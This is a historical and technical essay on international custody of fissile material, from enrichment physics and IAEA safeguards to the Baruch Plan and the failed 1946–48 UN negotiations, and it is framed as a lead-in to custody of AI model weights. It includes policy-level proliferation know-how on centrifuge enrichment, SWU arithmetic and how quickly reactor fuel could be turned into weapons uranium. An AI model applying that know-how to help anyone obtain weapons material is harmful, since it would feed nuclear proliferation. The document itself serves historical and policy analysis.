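# International custody of nuclear materials, from the Baruch Plan to the IAEA fuel bank, and what carries over to AI model weights

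## What fissile material is and what custody of it means

International custody of nuclear materials is an arrangement in which a body acting for many governments owns or holds material that a single state could otherwise turn into weapons. Governments have proposed such arrangements repeatedly since 1946. Several failed in negotiation and a few came into force, and they differ widely in which material the body accepts and on what terms it releases it. The central institution in most of them is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based organisation in the United Nations family. This history is also relevant to the newer question of whether an outside body could hold the weights of a powerful AI model, which are the numbers, learned in training and stored in a file, that determine how the model behaves.

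The proposals concentrate on material because material is the hard part. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call the production of fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. Fissile material here means material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, chiefly plutonium and uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. (Physicists also use "fissile" more narrowly, for any isotope that slow neutrons can split. In that sense ordinary reactor fuel contains some fissile uranium, although nobody could make it explode as it stands.)

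### Enrichment and reprocessing

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus readily splits and releases two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Uranium-238 mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting, so too much of it stops the reaction. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, a May 2026 explainer by the physicist John Holdren, gives the best concentration of uranium-235 for today's standard power reactors as around 5%, while weapon designers prefer above 90%. The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* classifies enriched uranium as low-enriched (LEU) below 20% uranium-235 and highly enriched (HEU) at 20% or above.

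Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant must separate them by their slight difference in mass. Nearly all plants now do this with gas centrifuges. Workers first turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a tall cylinder whose rotor spins at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each machine has such a small effect, operators link hundreds or thousands into a cascade. Pipes carry the richer gas forward to the next machine and the poorer gas back to the previous one. The enriched product leaves at one end of the cascade and the depleted remainder, known as tails, at the other.

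The centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for weapons. According to Wood and colleagues, a centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas, which an operator can flush in less than an hour. Even first-generation machines need just 30 to 40 stages in series to reach weapons levels. A state that has been making LEU can therefore feed its product back into the same cascade and start producing HEU within days. By Holdren's figures, the centrifuges needed to supply one large power reactor could instead enrich enough uranium each year for about 15 bombs of the simplest design, or about twice as many of a more efficient one.

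Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but it forms inside any uranium-fuelled reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and changes over hours and days into plutonium-239. Some of that plutonium splits in the reactor and adds to its output. The rest stays in the spent fuel, mixed with unused uranium and intensely radioactive fission products. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, a plant can separate them chemically, without having to sort isotopes. This process is called reprocessing. The separated plutonium can be used in new reactor fuel, blended with uranium, or in the core of a bomb.

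Holdren considers reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous and harder to hide than enrichment. Even so, Berkhout (1997), in *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, estimated the world's surplus of separated civil plutonium at about 150 tonnes, and expected it to grow because reprocessing plants were separating plutonium faster than reactors were using it.

### Why reactor fuel is most of the way to a bomb

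It would be natural to suppose that uranium at 5% is only a twentieth of the way to pure uranium-235, and so poses little danger. The effort of enrichment does not rise in that way. Engineers measure it in separative work units (SWU), which have the dimension of kilograms and do not measure energy. If a plant takes in a mass F of feed and turns out a mass P of product and a mass T of tails, with uranium-235 fractions f, p and t, the separative work is

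SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f),

where V is the value function

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)).

The masses follow from the fact that no uranium disappears: F = P(p − t)/(f − t), and T = F − P.

The value function looks arbitrary, and its history only partly explains its shape. Bernstein (2009), in *SWU for U and Me*, traces it to an unpublished 1941 paper by the physicist Paul Dirac and a 1942 paper by Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls. Fuchs and Peierls began with entropy, which here measures how thoroughly two substances are mixed. Shifting a concentration x by a small step d changes the entropy by an amount proportional to d²/(x(1 − x)). They then divided by x(1 − x) again, reasoning that only this fraction of molecule pairs are unlike and that effort spent on like pairs achieves nothing. The result, 1/(x(1 − x))², is the second derivative of V. Bernstein finds the second division hard to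 understand, since a centrifuge acts on single molecules, not pairs. The industry uses the SWU regardless, and the European enrichment company Urenco announced in 2007 that it had delivered its 200 millionth.

Making 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium (0.711%), with tails of 0.3%, takes 218 kg of natural uranium by the balance equation (F = 0.897/0.00411) and 193 SWU by the formula.

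Suppose the plant stops partway, at 4.95%, a normal level for reactor fuel. Each kilogram at that level takes 11.3 kg of natural uranium and 7.10 SWU. To make 1 kg at 90%, the plant needs 19.3 kg of this fuel as feed. Making that fuel takes 19.3 × 7.10 = 137 SWU, and enriching it to 90% takes only 56 more. So 71% of the total 193 SWU has been done while the uranium is still ordinary reactor fuel.

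Holdren does the same calculation for 5% fuel and a 93% product and also gets 71%. Bernstein (2010), in *Another Dirac*, gives figures for a 95% product and tails of 0.25%. Each kilogram of uranium-235 in that product takes 232 SWU to produce from natural uranium, 72 from uranium at 4.4%, and 23 from uranium at 19.9%, just under the limit for LEU. He compares the task to finding needles in a haystack, which gets easier as the hay thins out. In the worked example, 199 of the 218 kg of natural uranium leave as tails in the first stage, so the centrifuges in the second stage have only 19 kg to process.

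A stock of reactor fuel is a weapons concern because a state with centrifuges could enrich it further. A large reactor takes in about 20 tonnes of 5% fuel a year. At Holdren's ratio of 19.7 kg of fuel to each kilogram of weapons uranium, such a state could turn one year's supply into roughly a tonne of uranium enriched to 93%. The stock is a much smaller concern in a country without centrifuges, so it matters a good deal where a custodian keeps it.

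### Significant quantities

The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to judge how much missing material would be serious. It defines this as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The values are 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for HEU, and 75 kg of contained uranium-235 for LEU. These values include an allowance for processing losses, so they differ from critical masses, the minimum amounts needed to sustain a chain reaction.

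The IAEA plans its inspections around the significant quantity. At each plant, it aims to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more over an accounting period, whether all at once or gradually. How often inspectors must visit also depends on the conversion time, the IAEA's estimate of how long a prepared state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium or HEU metal, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for LEU.

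A bomb can require less than a significant quantity, though people often misread the figure as the minimum. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against this misreading and notes that the US Department of Energy works with 4 kg of plutonium, half the international figure. Holdren's range for an implosion weapon, 20 to 25 kg of uranium enriched to 93%, also starts below the IAEA's figure, since 20 kg of such uranium contains less than 19 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA could lower its values, but they depend partly on its budget. Moore points out that halving the plutonium figure would require inspections about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money.

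The significant quantity for LEU is 75 kg of uranium-235, which at 4.95% enrichment means about 1.5 tonnes of fuel. Enriching that fuel to 90%, with tails of 0.3%, would yield HEU containing about 71 kg of uranium-235, close to three significant quantities of HEU. LEU is considered less dangerous because the remaining steps to a weapon take time, but centrifuges have weakened that argument. Wood and colleagues argue that a state with enough centrifuges could produce a weapon's worth of HEU before other governments had time to respond.

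### Title, custody and safeguards

The term international "control" of nuclear material lumps together several rights that different parties can hold. For example, Country A might own a drum containing 8 kg of separated plutonium, while Country B keeps the drum in a vault and C, an international inspectorate, visits twice a year.

Suppose three parties, A, B and C, have different powers over a drum of plutonium. A has title, or legal ownership, so it can sell the plutonium to another country without anyone moving the drum. B has possession, and its guards stand at the storeroom door. C has the power to inspect. It can weigh the drum, seal it and return to check whether the seal is intact, but it cannot fetch the drum for A or keep A away from it.

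Permission to use the material is a separate right, and it may lie with none of these three. If A extracted the plutonium from fuel that country E sold on condition of approving any later use, A owns material that it may not put into a reactor until E agrees. The last right is the power to release, which is the right to decide whether the drum leaves the vault. If A's contract with B obliges B to return the drum on request, B is only storing it, and the plutonium is about as available to A as it would be at home, apart from the time needed to transport it. If B may ask what A wants the plutonium for and refuse to return it, A has given up some control over its own material. The contract could also split this power, so that the vault opens only when B and C both consent.

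From here on, custody means physically holding the material and controlling who may reach it. It can exist without title, as B's does. An international organisation's custody can be weaker than it looks, because the organisation has no territory of its own. Its vault must stand in a host state, whose police or army could ultimately break in.

Safeguards differ from custody, although the IAEA is associated with both. Under safeguards, the material stays under national control. A plant's operator records what enters and leaves, and periodically measures what is there. The IAEA checks these records against its own measurements and assesses whether ordinary measurement error could explain any gap. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. Safeguards are meant to deter diversion through the risk of early detection, but the IAEA acknowledges that it cannot offer absolute assurance.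 Wood and colleagues state that safeguards exist to detect a violation early enough for governments to stop it by political means, and that preventing proliferation is not the role of safeguards.

The difference matters when A decides to break the rules. If the drum sits in A's own store under safeguards, A's staff can carry it out that night. Stopping A then depends on inspectors noticing, and other governments acting, within the week or so that conversion takes. If an international custodian holds the drum in another country, A has to persuade, deceive or overpower the custodian before conversion can begin. This extra protection depends on the custodian controlling release, so custody does little more than safeguards if the owner can withdraw material on demand.

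### The schemes by date

The IAEA's founding Statute gave it the right to take custody of nuclear material as well as the task of inspection. David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* traces the Agency to a speech by President Eisenhower in December 1953. It says that by 1958, two years after 81 nations had approved the Statute, politics had made some of the Agency's main tasks impracticable. Berkhout found in 1997 that the Agency had never exercised its custody rights. The table compares IAEA custody with the other main schemes.

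| Scheme | Year | Material | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal report and Baruch Plan | 1946 | Uranium and all fissile material, with the mines and plants | Soviet Union rejected the plan |
| IAEA pool | Proposed 1953, Statute approved 1956 | Uranium and fissile material contributed by states | Agency founded; custody rights unused by 1997 |
| Euratom ownership | Treaty signed 1957 | Fissile material in civil use in member states | In force |
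| International Plutonium Storage | 1978–1982 | Separated plutonium beyond current needs | No agreement |
| IAEA fuel bank, Kazakhstan | Approved 2010, stocked 2019 | LEU | In operation |
| Transfers of Iranian uranium | From 2009 | Enriched uranium | The 2009 exchange never took place; a large shipment went to Russia in 2015 |

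## The 1946 American plan: an international owner for all dangerous nuclear activity

In 1946 the United States proposed the first and most sweeping of these schemes. A single international body would have controlled the world's uranium from the mine onward, run every plant able to make fissile material in quantity, and leased reactor fuel to governments only in a form that the plan's designers thought unfit for bombs. The same body would have held title to fissile material, had custody of it, and had the power to release it.

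In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons and that no adequate defence against them existed. They asked the United Nations to set up a commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly did so in January 1946. To work out an American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which gave the detailed study to a board of five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the board. Its other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries.

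Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, in about seven weeks. They described the scheme it proposed as a place to begin, not a final plan.

### Why inspection would not be enough

The board first tried to design an inspection system, but gave up. Inspection was the obvious remedy for the weakness of a treaty that bans only bombs. Such a treaty leaves each country with its mines, enrichment plants and reactors, and most of the route from uranium ore to reactor fuel is also the route to a bomb. Without inspectors, a country's neighbours would have only its promise not to build one.

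Barnard and colleagues thought inspectors would struggle even on technical grounds. Inspectors would have to watch every stage of every route from ore to weapon. They would also have to understand each plant as well as the people running it, because they couldn't search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. For a single gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers, the board cited an estimate of 300 inspectors. They would check staff as well as instruments, and track where scientists, technologists and probably students were working. The board doubted that good engineers would take a job auditing others and looking for bad faith. It also expected Americans to resent foreign inspectors as much as anybody else.

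The board's more serious objection was that the fear of evasion would itself produce evasion. Suppose A and B both run reactors that make plutonium, and both have promised not to use it in weapons. A cannot be sure that B is keeping its promise, and if B is cheating while A is not, A may one day face a surprise attack with weapons it cannot match. So A has a reason to start a small secret weapons programme, even if it would much prefer that neither country had one, and B has the same reason. Better inspectors would reduce the fear but not remove it, because each country would still have a plant that it could turn to making weapons.

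Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, found that the board's case rested partly on a technical premise but mainly on national rivalry. This affects how well the case has aged, because better instruments can solve measurement problems but do little about a rival country's motives. The IAEA's later safeguards rely on the arrangement the board called hopeless, but they aim only at early detection, a more modest goal than the board's.

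### Possession as the violation

The board reasoned that if rivalry over dangerous plants makes inspection fail, countries must give up the legal right to run them. An international body would run them instead, so a country running such a plant would itself be evidence of a violation.

Suppose surveyors find a working uranium mine in country A. Under a treaty that permits peaceful mining, the mine alone doesn't prove a breach. Inspectors have to follow the ore through the refinery and the reactor and show that some of the product went to weapons, or was meant to. Under the board's rule, only the international body may mine uranium, so A is in breach as soon as it opens the mine, whatever it plans to do with the ore. The board called such a mine a "red light". The same rule covered reactors for making plutonium and any interference with the international body's own plants.

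This gave the plan two advantages over a ban on bombs. Nobody would have to prove intent, which a government can always dispute. Other countries would also learn of a violation when it was still a mine or a building site, years before it could produce a weapon, while they had time to act.

The rule settles what the discovery of a mine proves, but somebody still has to discover it. The board argued that rich uranium deposits occur in few places, and that a programme running from mine to bomb would be too large to hide. Both points were weaker than they looked. Wu records that the principles behind President Truman's atomic policy included an acknowledgement that poorer ores are widely distributed. And the board based its picture of a bomb programme on the wartime enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which were enormous and consumed huge amounts of power. The board itself warned that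 no law of nature required this, and gas centrifuges later made it possible to build smaller plants that used less power.

The plan kept some inspection. Geologists would survey for uranium continuously and could return to any region if new knowledge justified it. If the international body suspected a site it had no right to enter, it would present its evidence to an outside tribunal, perhaps the International Court, which could then ask the government concerned to let inspectors in. Barnard and colleagues admitted that this idea raised many unanswered questions, and they did not explain what would happen if the government refused.

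### The line between safe and dangerous

The board named its proposed owner the Atomic Development Authority. It argued against giving the Authority control of every nuclear activity, in a chapter that appears in full in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. It said a complete monopoly would disrupt American industry, among others, and that people would find it irksome, which might in time erode support for the whole scheme.

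The Authority therefore needed a test for which activities were dangerous. The board called an activity dangerous if the installation, as built or after subtle changes, would solve any one of the three main problems in making a weapon: getting the raw material, producing enough fissile material of the right quality, and turning that material into a bomb. Mining counted as dangerous, even though someone who only mines is a long way from having a bomb. Activities involving only small quantities did not count.

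| Activity | Who could carry it out | The board's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine, science and industry | Anyone | No reason to restrict it on grounds of safety |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | States and their citizens, under licence | Too little material, and of the wrong quality, even if someone pooled the fuel of many reactors |
| Running power reactors on denatured fuel, with no other uranium or thorium inside | States and their citizens, under licence and some supervision | Two or three years from diversion to a small number of weapons |
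| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority only | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | The Authority only | Produces fissile material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | The Authority only | Produces fissile material |
| Research and development on atomic explosives | The Authority only | Solves the problem of making the weapon |

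"Denatured" fuel is fissile material deliberately made unfit for bombs, and much of what the table lists as safe depends on it.

Uranium headed the dangerous list because it is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a somewhat more abundant metal, cannot do so by itself. But a state with a fair amount of uranium could use it to turn thorium into another nuclear explosive, uranium-233, so the board wanted to control thorium too in case some uranium escaped its control. Wu points out that uranium-233 was still secret in 1946, which made the reason for controlling thorium hard to explain in public.

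The board wanted the Authority to re-examine the line between safe and dangerous activities constantly, and to move activities across it in either direction as knowledge advanced. Moving an activity from dangerous to safe would be easy enough, but to move one from safe to dangerous, the Authority would have to take back reactors and fuel from countries that had built industries around them. The board raised this problem itself and left it to whoever would write the Authority's charter.

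### Leases, power and research

Licensed activities would depend on fuel leased from the Authority. A government wanting a research reactor would send its design to the Authority for approval and advice, and would receive a licence and fuel that remained the Authority's property. For a power reactor, the Authority would also check that the design had no place to insert uranium or thorium, from which the operator could breed new fissile material. It might require that the iron or lead parts of the structure be impossible to remove. Its engineers would visit often, partly to help the operators and partly to look around, and the lease would give them the right to enter.

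An owner can also make nuclear activity easier to control before anything is built, while an inspector has to work with the plant that exists. The Authority could choose an enrichment process because its output was easy to account for, or leave a deposit in the ground because the ore would be hard to audit. The board considered it very important that the same people plan for both production and control. Later technical change may have weakened this part of its case the least.

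Under this division, the Authority would have owned about half of all nuclear power. A power reactor that the board classed as safe uses up its fuel and makes none, so its plutonium has to come from reactors loaded with uranium, which the board classed as dangerous. Those reactors also produce heat, which better designs than those of 1946 could turn into electricity. The board estimated that each kilowatt from safe reactors would require about one kilowatt from the dangerous reactors that made their fuel.

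The board did not derive this ratio, but a rough count of neutrons makes it plausible. Of the two or three neutrons from each fission, one must split another nucleus to sustain the reaction, and some are lost. That leaves roughly one to convert a uranium-238 nucleus into plutonium. So each fission in the Authority's reactor makes fuel for about one fission in a national reactor, and the two release similar amounts of energy. To keep the Authority out of domestic electricity policy, the board suggested that the Authority hand over its electricity at the plant and let each country distribute it.

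The Authority's other large duty was research. The board thought a body that only policed would soon fall behind the people it was policing and fail to recognise a new route to a bomb. The board also expected such a body to have trouble hiring, since able scientists want to build things. So the Authority was to design reactors, improve extraction methods and study explosives. Only its laboratories could lawfully have done research on atomic bombs, anywhere in the world. The board defended this monopoly by arguing that ignorance of what such weapons might become was itself dangerous.

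The Authority would have so much power that it would need oversight. The board suggested that some organ of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council, oversee it roughly as congressional committees oversee American agencies. The board said little about voting, or about what other countries could do if one group of governments came to dominate the Authority. Taking the plants out of national hands would remove them as an object of rivalry, but governments would then compete for influence over the Authority that owned them.

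### Spreading the plants so that seizure would not pay

Each of the Authority's plants and stockpiles would be on some country's territory, and the board accepted that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token force against that country's military.

To guard against seizure, the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed spreading the international Authority's plants and stocks among countries. If one country seized the reactors on its soil, another could take over similar reactors within its own borders, so the first would have revealed its intentions without gaining a lead. The Authority would also lengthen the warning time by keeping its stocks small and, where possible, denatured or dilute. Under these conditions, the report's board of consultants estimated that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to influence a war (chapter on organisation,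 reproduced by Atomic Archive).

This is a plan for security after the custodian has failed, a possibility few later schemes have addressed as directly. It ultimately relied on other states' ability to build bombs themselves. That would have protected the larger powers, which could expect to have plants on their territory, but not a small country next to a host state, which would have had no plant to seize.

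Spreading the plants had another drawback. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, estimated that another country would need several years to produce a bomb from scratch. Once the Authority had built plants in several countries and the basic knowledge had spread, he thought a host state could seize one and have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner with secret preparation. By his estimates, the plan would have shortened the time a host state without a nuclear industry needed to produce a bomb. The board argued that the extra danger mattered less than the balance and the clear signal.

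### Denaturing

A plant can denature plutonium or uranium-235 by mixing in another isotope of the same element. The mixture can still power a reactor but makes a poor explosive. Chemistry cannot undo the mixing, so a state that wants the pure material back has to separate the isotopes, as in enrichment.

Official secrecy kept the board from publishing the details, but the physics is now well known. Uranium-238 dilutes uranium-235, so denatured uranium is much the same as today's LEU. For plutonium, the diluent is mainly plutonium-240, which emits neutrons spontaneously. These neutrons tend to start the chain reaction before the bomb's core is fully compressed, which weakens the explosion.

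The board qualified its claim. It said that denatured material was unsuitable for bombs by the methods then known, but that future methods might change this, and that a state with considerable skill could remove the denaturant in a plant smaller than Oak Ridge. It also wanted power reactors supervised even when they ran on denatured fuel. These cautions received less attention than the claim itself. Time magazine called the statement on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report and took the whole plan to depend on it.

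Critics soon challenged the idea in public. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project and sat on Acheson's committee, called together twelve of the project's leading scientists to answer them, including Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, another member of the board. In the statement that the State Department (1946) released on 9 April, twelve days after it published the report, the scientists conceded a good deal. They wrote that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety, and that the report had never claimed it could. Building the separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, or some months if the plants already existed. For some materials, a denaturant would make a weapon much less effective but would not prevent one from being made.

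The middle point matters most for uranium, because most of the enrichment work needed for weapons uranium has already been done in making reactor fuel. Dilution delays a weapon only while the holder has no means of enrichment. Denatured uranium was therefore safe to lease only if the ban on national enrichment held. Dilution has another drawback, which the board's published account does not mention. The board described its safe reactors as burning fuel without making more, but some of the uranium-238 in the mixture would turn into plutonium.

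The idea failed completely for plutonium. In 1977 the US government disclosed that in 1962 it had successfully exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a large share of the heavier isotopes. The IAEA applies the same significant quantity to reactor-grade and weapons-grade plutonium.

*Time* had still overstated how much the plan depended on denaturing. The case against inspection, the rule about possession and the spreading of plants did not need it, but the offer to national users did. Without denaturing, power reactors running on plutonium would have counted as dangerous, and the Authority's share of nuclear power would have grown well beyond half. Countries would then have been handing over far more than the board had told them.

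### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Baruch in March 1946 to represent the United States in the new commission, and Baruch presented the plan there on 14 June. The board's report was already public by then, which left him limited room to change it. Government historians judge that he adopted most of the board's plan and made one major change, on enforcement, according to OSTI's *international control*, a page from the US Energy Department's scientific information office. The text of the speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), mostly supports this, but it also contains smaller changes.

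The board had set no penalties. A violation was a signal, and other countries would respond to it as they saw fit, alone or together. According to the historians at OSTI, the silence was deliberate, because terms of punishment might have suggested distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch put punishment at the centre and listed five offences:

1. possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
2. illegally possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb;
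3. seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or had licensed;
4. wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
5. setting up or running a dangerous project without the Authority's licence or against its terms.

The second and fifth make crimes of what the board had treated as warning signs. Baruch named no specific penalties, though he is often credited with doing so. He asked that penalties be as severe as the nations might wish and as immediate and certain as possible, and he mentioned the Nuremberg trials as a model for punishing individuals. He did not say who would carry out a sentence against a country, or how.

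Baruch also insisted that no country be able to veto punishment for violations. The United Nations Charter let any of the five great powers block penalties in the Security Council, and Baruch wanted to remove that power, though only in matters of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused. The board had mentioned the Security Council only as a possible overseer and had not addressed the veto.

Baruch was less strict about mines than the board. Barnard and colleagues wanted the Authority to own uranium and thorium deposits or hold them on effective leases, to do all the mining itself, and to own the refineries and the stocks of ore. Baruch asked only that the Authority bring supplies under its "dominion", with the pattern of control for each type of deposit depending on geology and economics. That wording would allow a private or national company to mine uranium under licence, which makes the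 plan less clear. If some national mines are lawful, finding one no longer proves a violation. Someone has to check whether the mine has a licence and whether all its ore goes where the licence says, which is the kind of inspection the board had tried to avoid.

Baruch also slightly loosened the terms for production plants. The board wanted the Authority to own and run them, whereas Baruch required it to have complete managerial control of the plants but to own only what they produced. He did not loosen the terms for the fissile material itself. He also kept the dispersal of plants and stocks, the Authority's monopoly on explosives research, and the licensing of safe activities, though he remarked that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure.

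Neither version settled what governments and companies would receive for the ore they gave up, how members would pay for the Authority, or which countries would get the first plants.

The largest gap was what would happen to the bombs the United States already had. The board wrote that no nation would legally own atomic weapons once the plan was in full operation, and that negotiators would have to schedule the end or transfer of the American stockpile, among other things. Acheson's committee added in its covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or on any particular date. Baruch went further and committed his government to an order of events. First the nations would agree on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set up the punishments. Then the United States would stop making bombs and give the Authority its full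 knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. Existing bombs, he said, would be "disposed of pursuant to the terms of the treaty."

Nobody had written the treaty. Earlier in the speech Baruch had said that his country stood ready to destroy the weapon, but the operative sentence did not specify destruction. The United States might have dismantled the bombs and delivered the plutonium and uranium to the Authority's stocks, or handed the bombs over whole. Handing them over whole would have made the Authority the world's only lawful nuclear power, with its bombs on the soil of whichever state hosted them.

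## Why the 1946–1948 negotiations failed: stages, inspection and the veto

Baruch's plan dealt with the American bombs last. On 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed dealing with them first. The two governments argued about the order for more than three years, in the twelve-member UN Atomic Energy Commission and in larger UN bodies, without settling it. They also disagreed about inspection and the veto. Historians differ on how much each dispute mattered and on whether any agreement was possible.

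### The Soviet counter-proposal

Gromyko introduced two resolutions. One contained a three-page treaty text, the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Signatories would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and to destroy existing ones, which only the United States had, within three months. A violation would count as a crime against humanity, but each country would set the penalties in its own law.

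The other resolution left the question of control to two committees. One would work out how to exchange scientific information, and the other would study how to make governments keep the ban. Nations would keep their own mines, enrichment plants and reactors, and the veto would apply to everything.

So the Soviet plan had no custodian. The historian Joseph Nogee, whom Wu quotes, thought it was a few principles with a deliberately vague promise of control rather than a plan. Gromyko defended it that July as the practical course. He said that other countries' proposals might look radical on the surface but could not get the world to its goal, according to *Soviet's Proposal*, a press report in Papers Past. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that historians doubt Moscow expected anyone to accept the plan. On this reading, Moscow proposed it for propaganda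 and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

### Three reports and no treaty

In July 1946 Gromyko told the Commission that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The delegates then turned to their scientists. In October a technical committee, which had deliberately ignored politics, reported that it had found nothing in the available facts to suggest that effective control was technically impossible. The Soviet member called even this conclusion hypothetical, because nearly all the information came from the Americans and he considered it incomplete.

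The Commission approved its first report, based largely on the American plan, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. An American government chronology held by ICAAD, a human rights organisation, dates the vote to 30 December. According to a news account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko had again asked that morning for an early treaty banning atomic weapons, while the report put the ban inside a single comprehensive treaty. Baruch and his staff resigned soon afterwards. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and in March 1947 the Council sent the question back to the Commission.

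The second report, in September 1947, again won ten votes, but this time the Soviet Union voted against it. It contained the fullest account yet of what international ownership would mean. The majority held that no country or person could safely own mined uranium ore, nuclear fuel or dangerous plants. An international agency would own them instead, "in the sense of a trust exercised on behalf of signatory States jointly."

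A trustee legally owns property but must manage it for others, on terms set by someone else. As a trustee, the agency would have owned the material without being free to decide what happened to it. The treaty would closely limit the agency's right to dispose of material. It would also fix how plants and stockpiles were distributed among countries, because the majority thought this distribution affected world security too much to leave to the agency. The agency would have to agree with each government on where to put plants in that country and on payment for the country's ore. The agency did not have to own mines or ore still in the ground.

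This partly addressed a danger that the Acheson-Lilienthal board had left open, that one group of governments might dominate the owning agency. A captured agency would have had fewer decisions to abuse. But the arrangement would have been rigid, since governments would have had to settle the most contentious allocations before the agency existed. Governments also discussed quotas for atomic production. A draft instruction to the Soviet delegation from November 1948 said that quotas would be useless until the weapons were banned. The British and Americans disagreed.

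The Security Council never discussed the second report, because it gave priority to Palestine and to the dispute between India and Pakistan. In May 1948 the Commission declared an impasse in its third report. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving all three reports. In the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the endorsement was not binding. At the Assembly's insistence, the Commission kept meeting until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

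### The order of surrender

The board of consultants did not want to write about the transition to international control because its members feared that a timetable would imply distrust of the Soviet Union and make the plan look American-made. Acheson's committee insisted that they do so. Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime head of research, pointed out that the United States was rapidly sending its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. General Groves wanted the stages spelled out so that Americans would know where they stood if somebody double-crossed them.

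The resulting chapter, available on Atomic Archive, sets only the beginning of the sequence, in which the Authority would survey the world's uranium and bring it under control. It leaves the timing of almost everything else to negotiation, including the transfer of the American plants and the fate of the bombs. The board assured readers that the existing plants would remain on American soil throughout, so that if the plan broke down the United States would be "in a favorable position".

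The table follows the order that Baruch's speech implied, and then Gromyko's.

| Step | What each side has given up | What each side has learned | What each side can do if the other quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 1: negotiate the treaty | US: some secret theory. USSR: nothing | USSR: enough theory to judge the plan. US: little | US keeps its bombs. USSR continues its own programme |
| American 2: survey and control uranium | Both: control of their ore. USSR: also the secrecy of its territory | US: how much uranium the USSR has, and where. USSR: American knowledge about ore | US has bombs, plants and a map of Soviet ore. USSR can take back its mines but has no bombs |
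| American 3: transfer plants to the Authority and build others abroad | US: legal control of its plants. USSR: the right to build its own | USSR: how the plants work. US: what the USSR has built | US can retake its plants and still has bombs. USSR can seize only what stands on its soil |
| American 4: stop making bombs and dispose of them, on no fixed date | US: its bombs | Both: most of what the other knows | Either can seize local plants, and would need perhaps a year to make enough weapons to influence a war |
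| Soviet 1: ban the weapons and destroy them within three months | US: its bombs. USSR: the right to make any | Neither: anything about secret work | US can rebuild from plants it still owns. USSR can continue in secret |
| Soviet 2: agree controls later | Both: some privacy at declared plants | Both: what those plants declare | Both still own their plants and can return to making weapons |

For the Soviet Union, the uranium survey was the worst stage of the American plan. In September 1946 Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, argued that the Soviet Union had only two cards, because the Americans didn't know how far its research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. Under the plan, he argued, it would have to show both at once, and "after we have seen her cards we will decide whether we want to continue". Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United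 States would have given up so little by then that it could stop with almost no loss.

The two countries would also have given up different kinds of asset. A country that quits can retake a plant on its own soil, but it cannot take back what another government has learned about the location of its mines.

The majority's timetable also gave the Soviet Union little reassurance. Under the first report, the Commission itself would decide when one stage was complete and the next could begin, and therefore when the United States had to hand over its bombs. The Soviet Union had just seen that the United States could count on ten of the Commission's twelve votes.

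The Soviet sequence put the risk on the United States instead. After three months the United States would have had no bombs and no means of checking whether anyone else was building them. It would have relied on a second agreement that even the Soviet Union admitted might never follow. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm.

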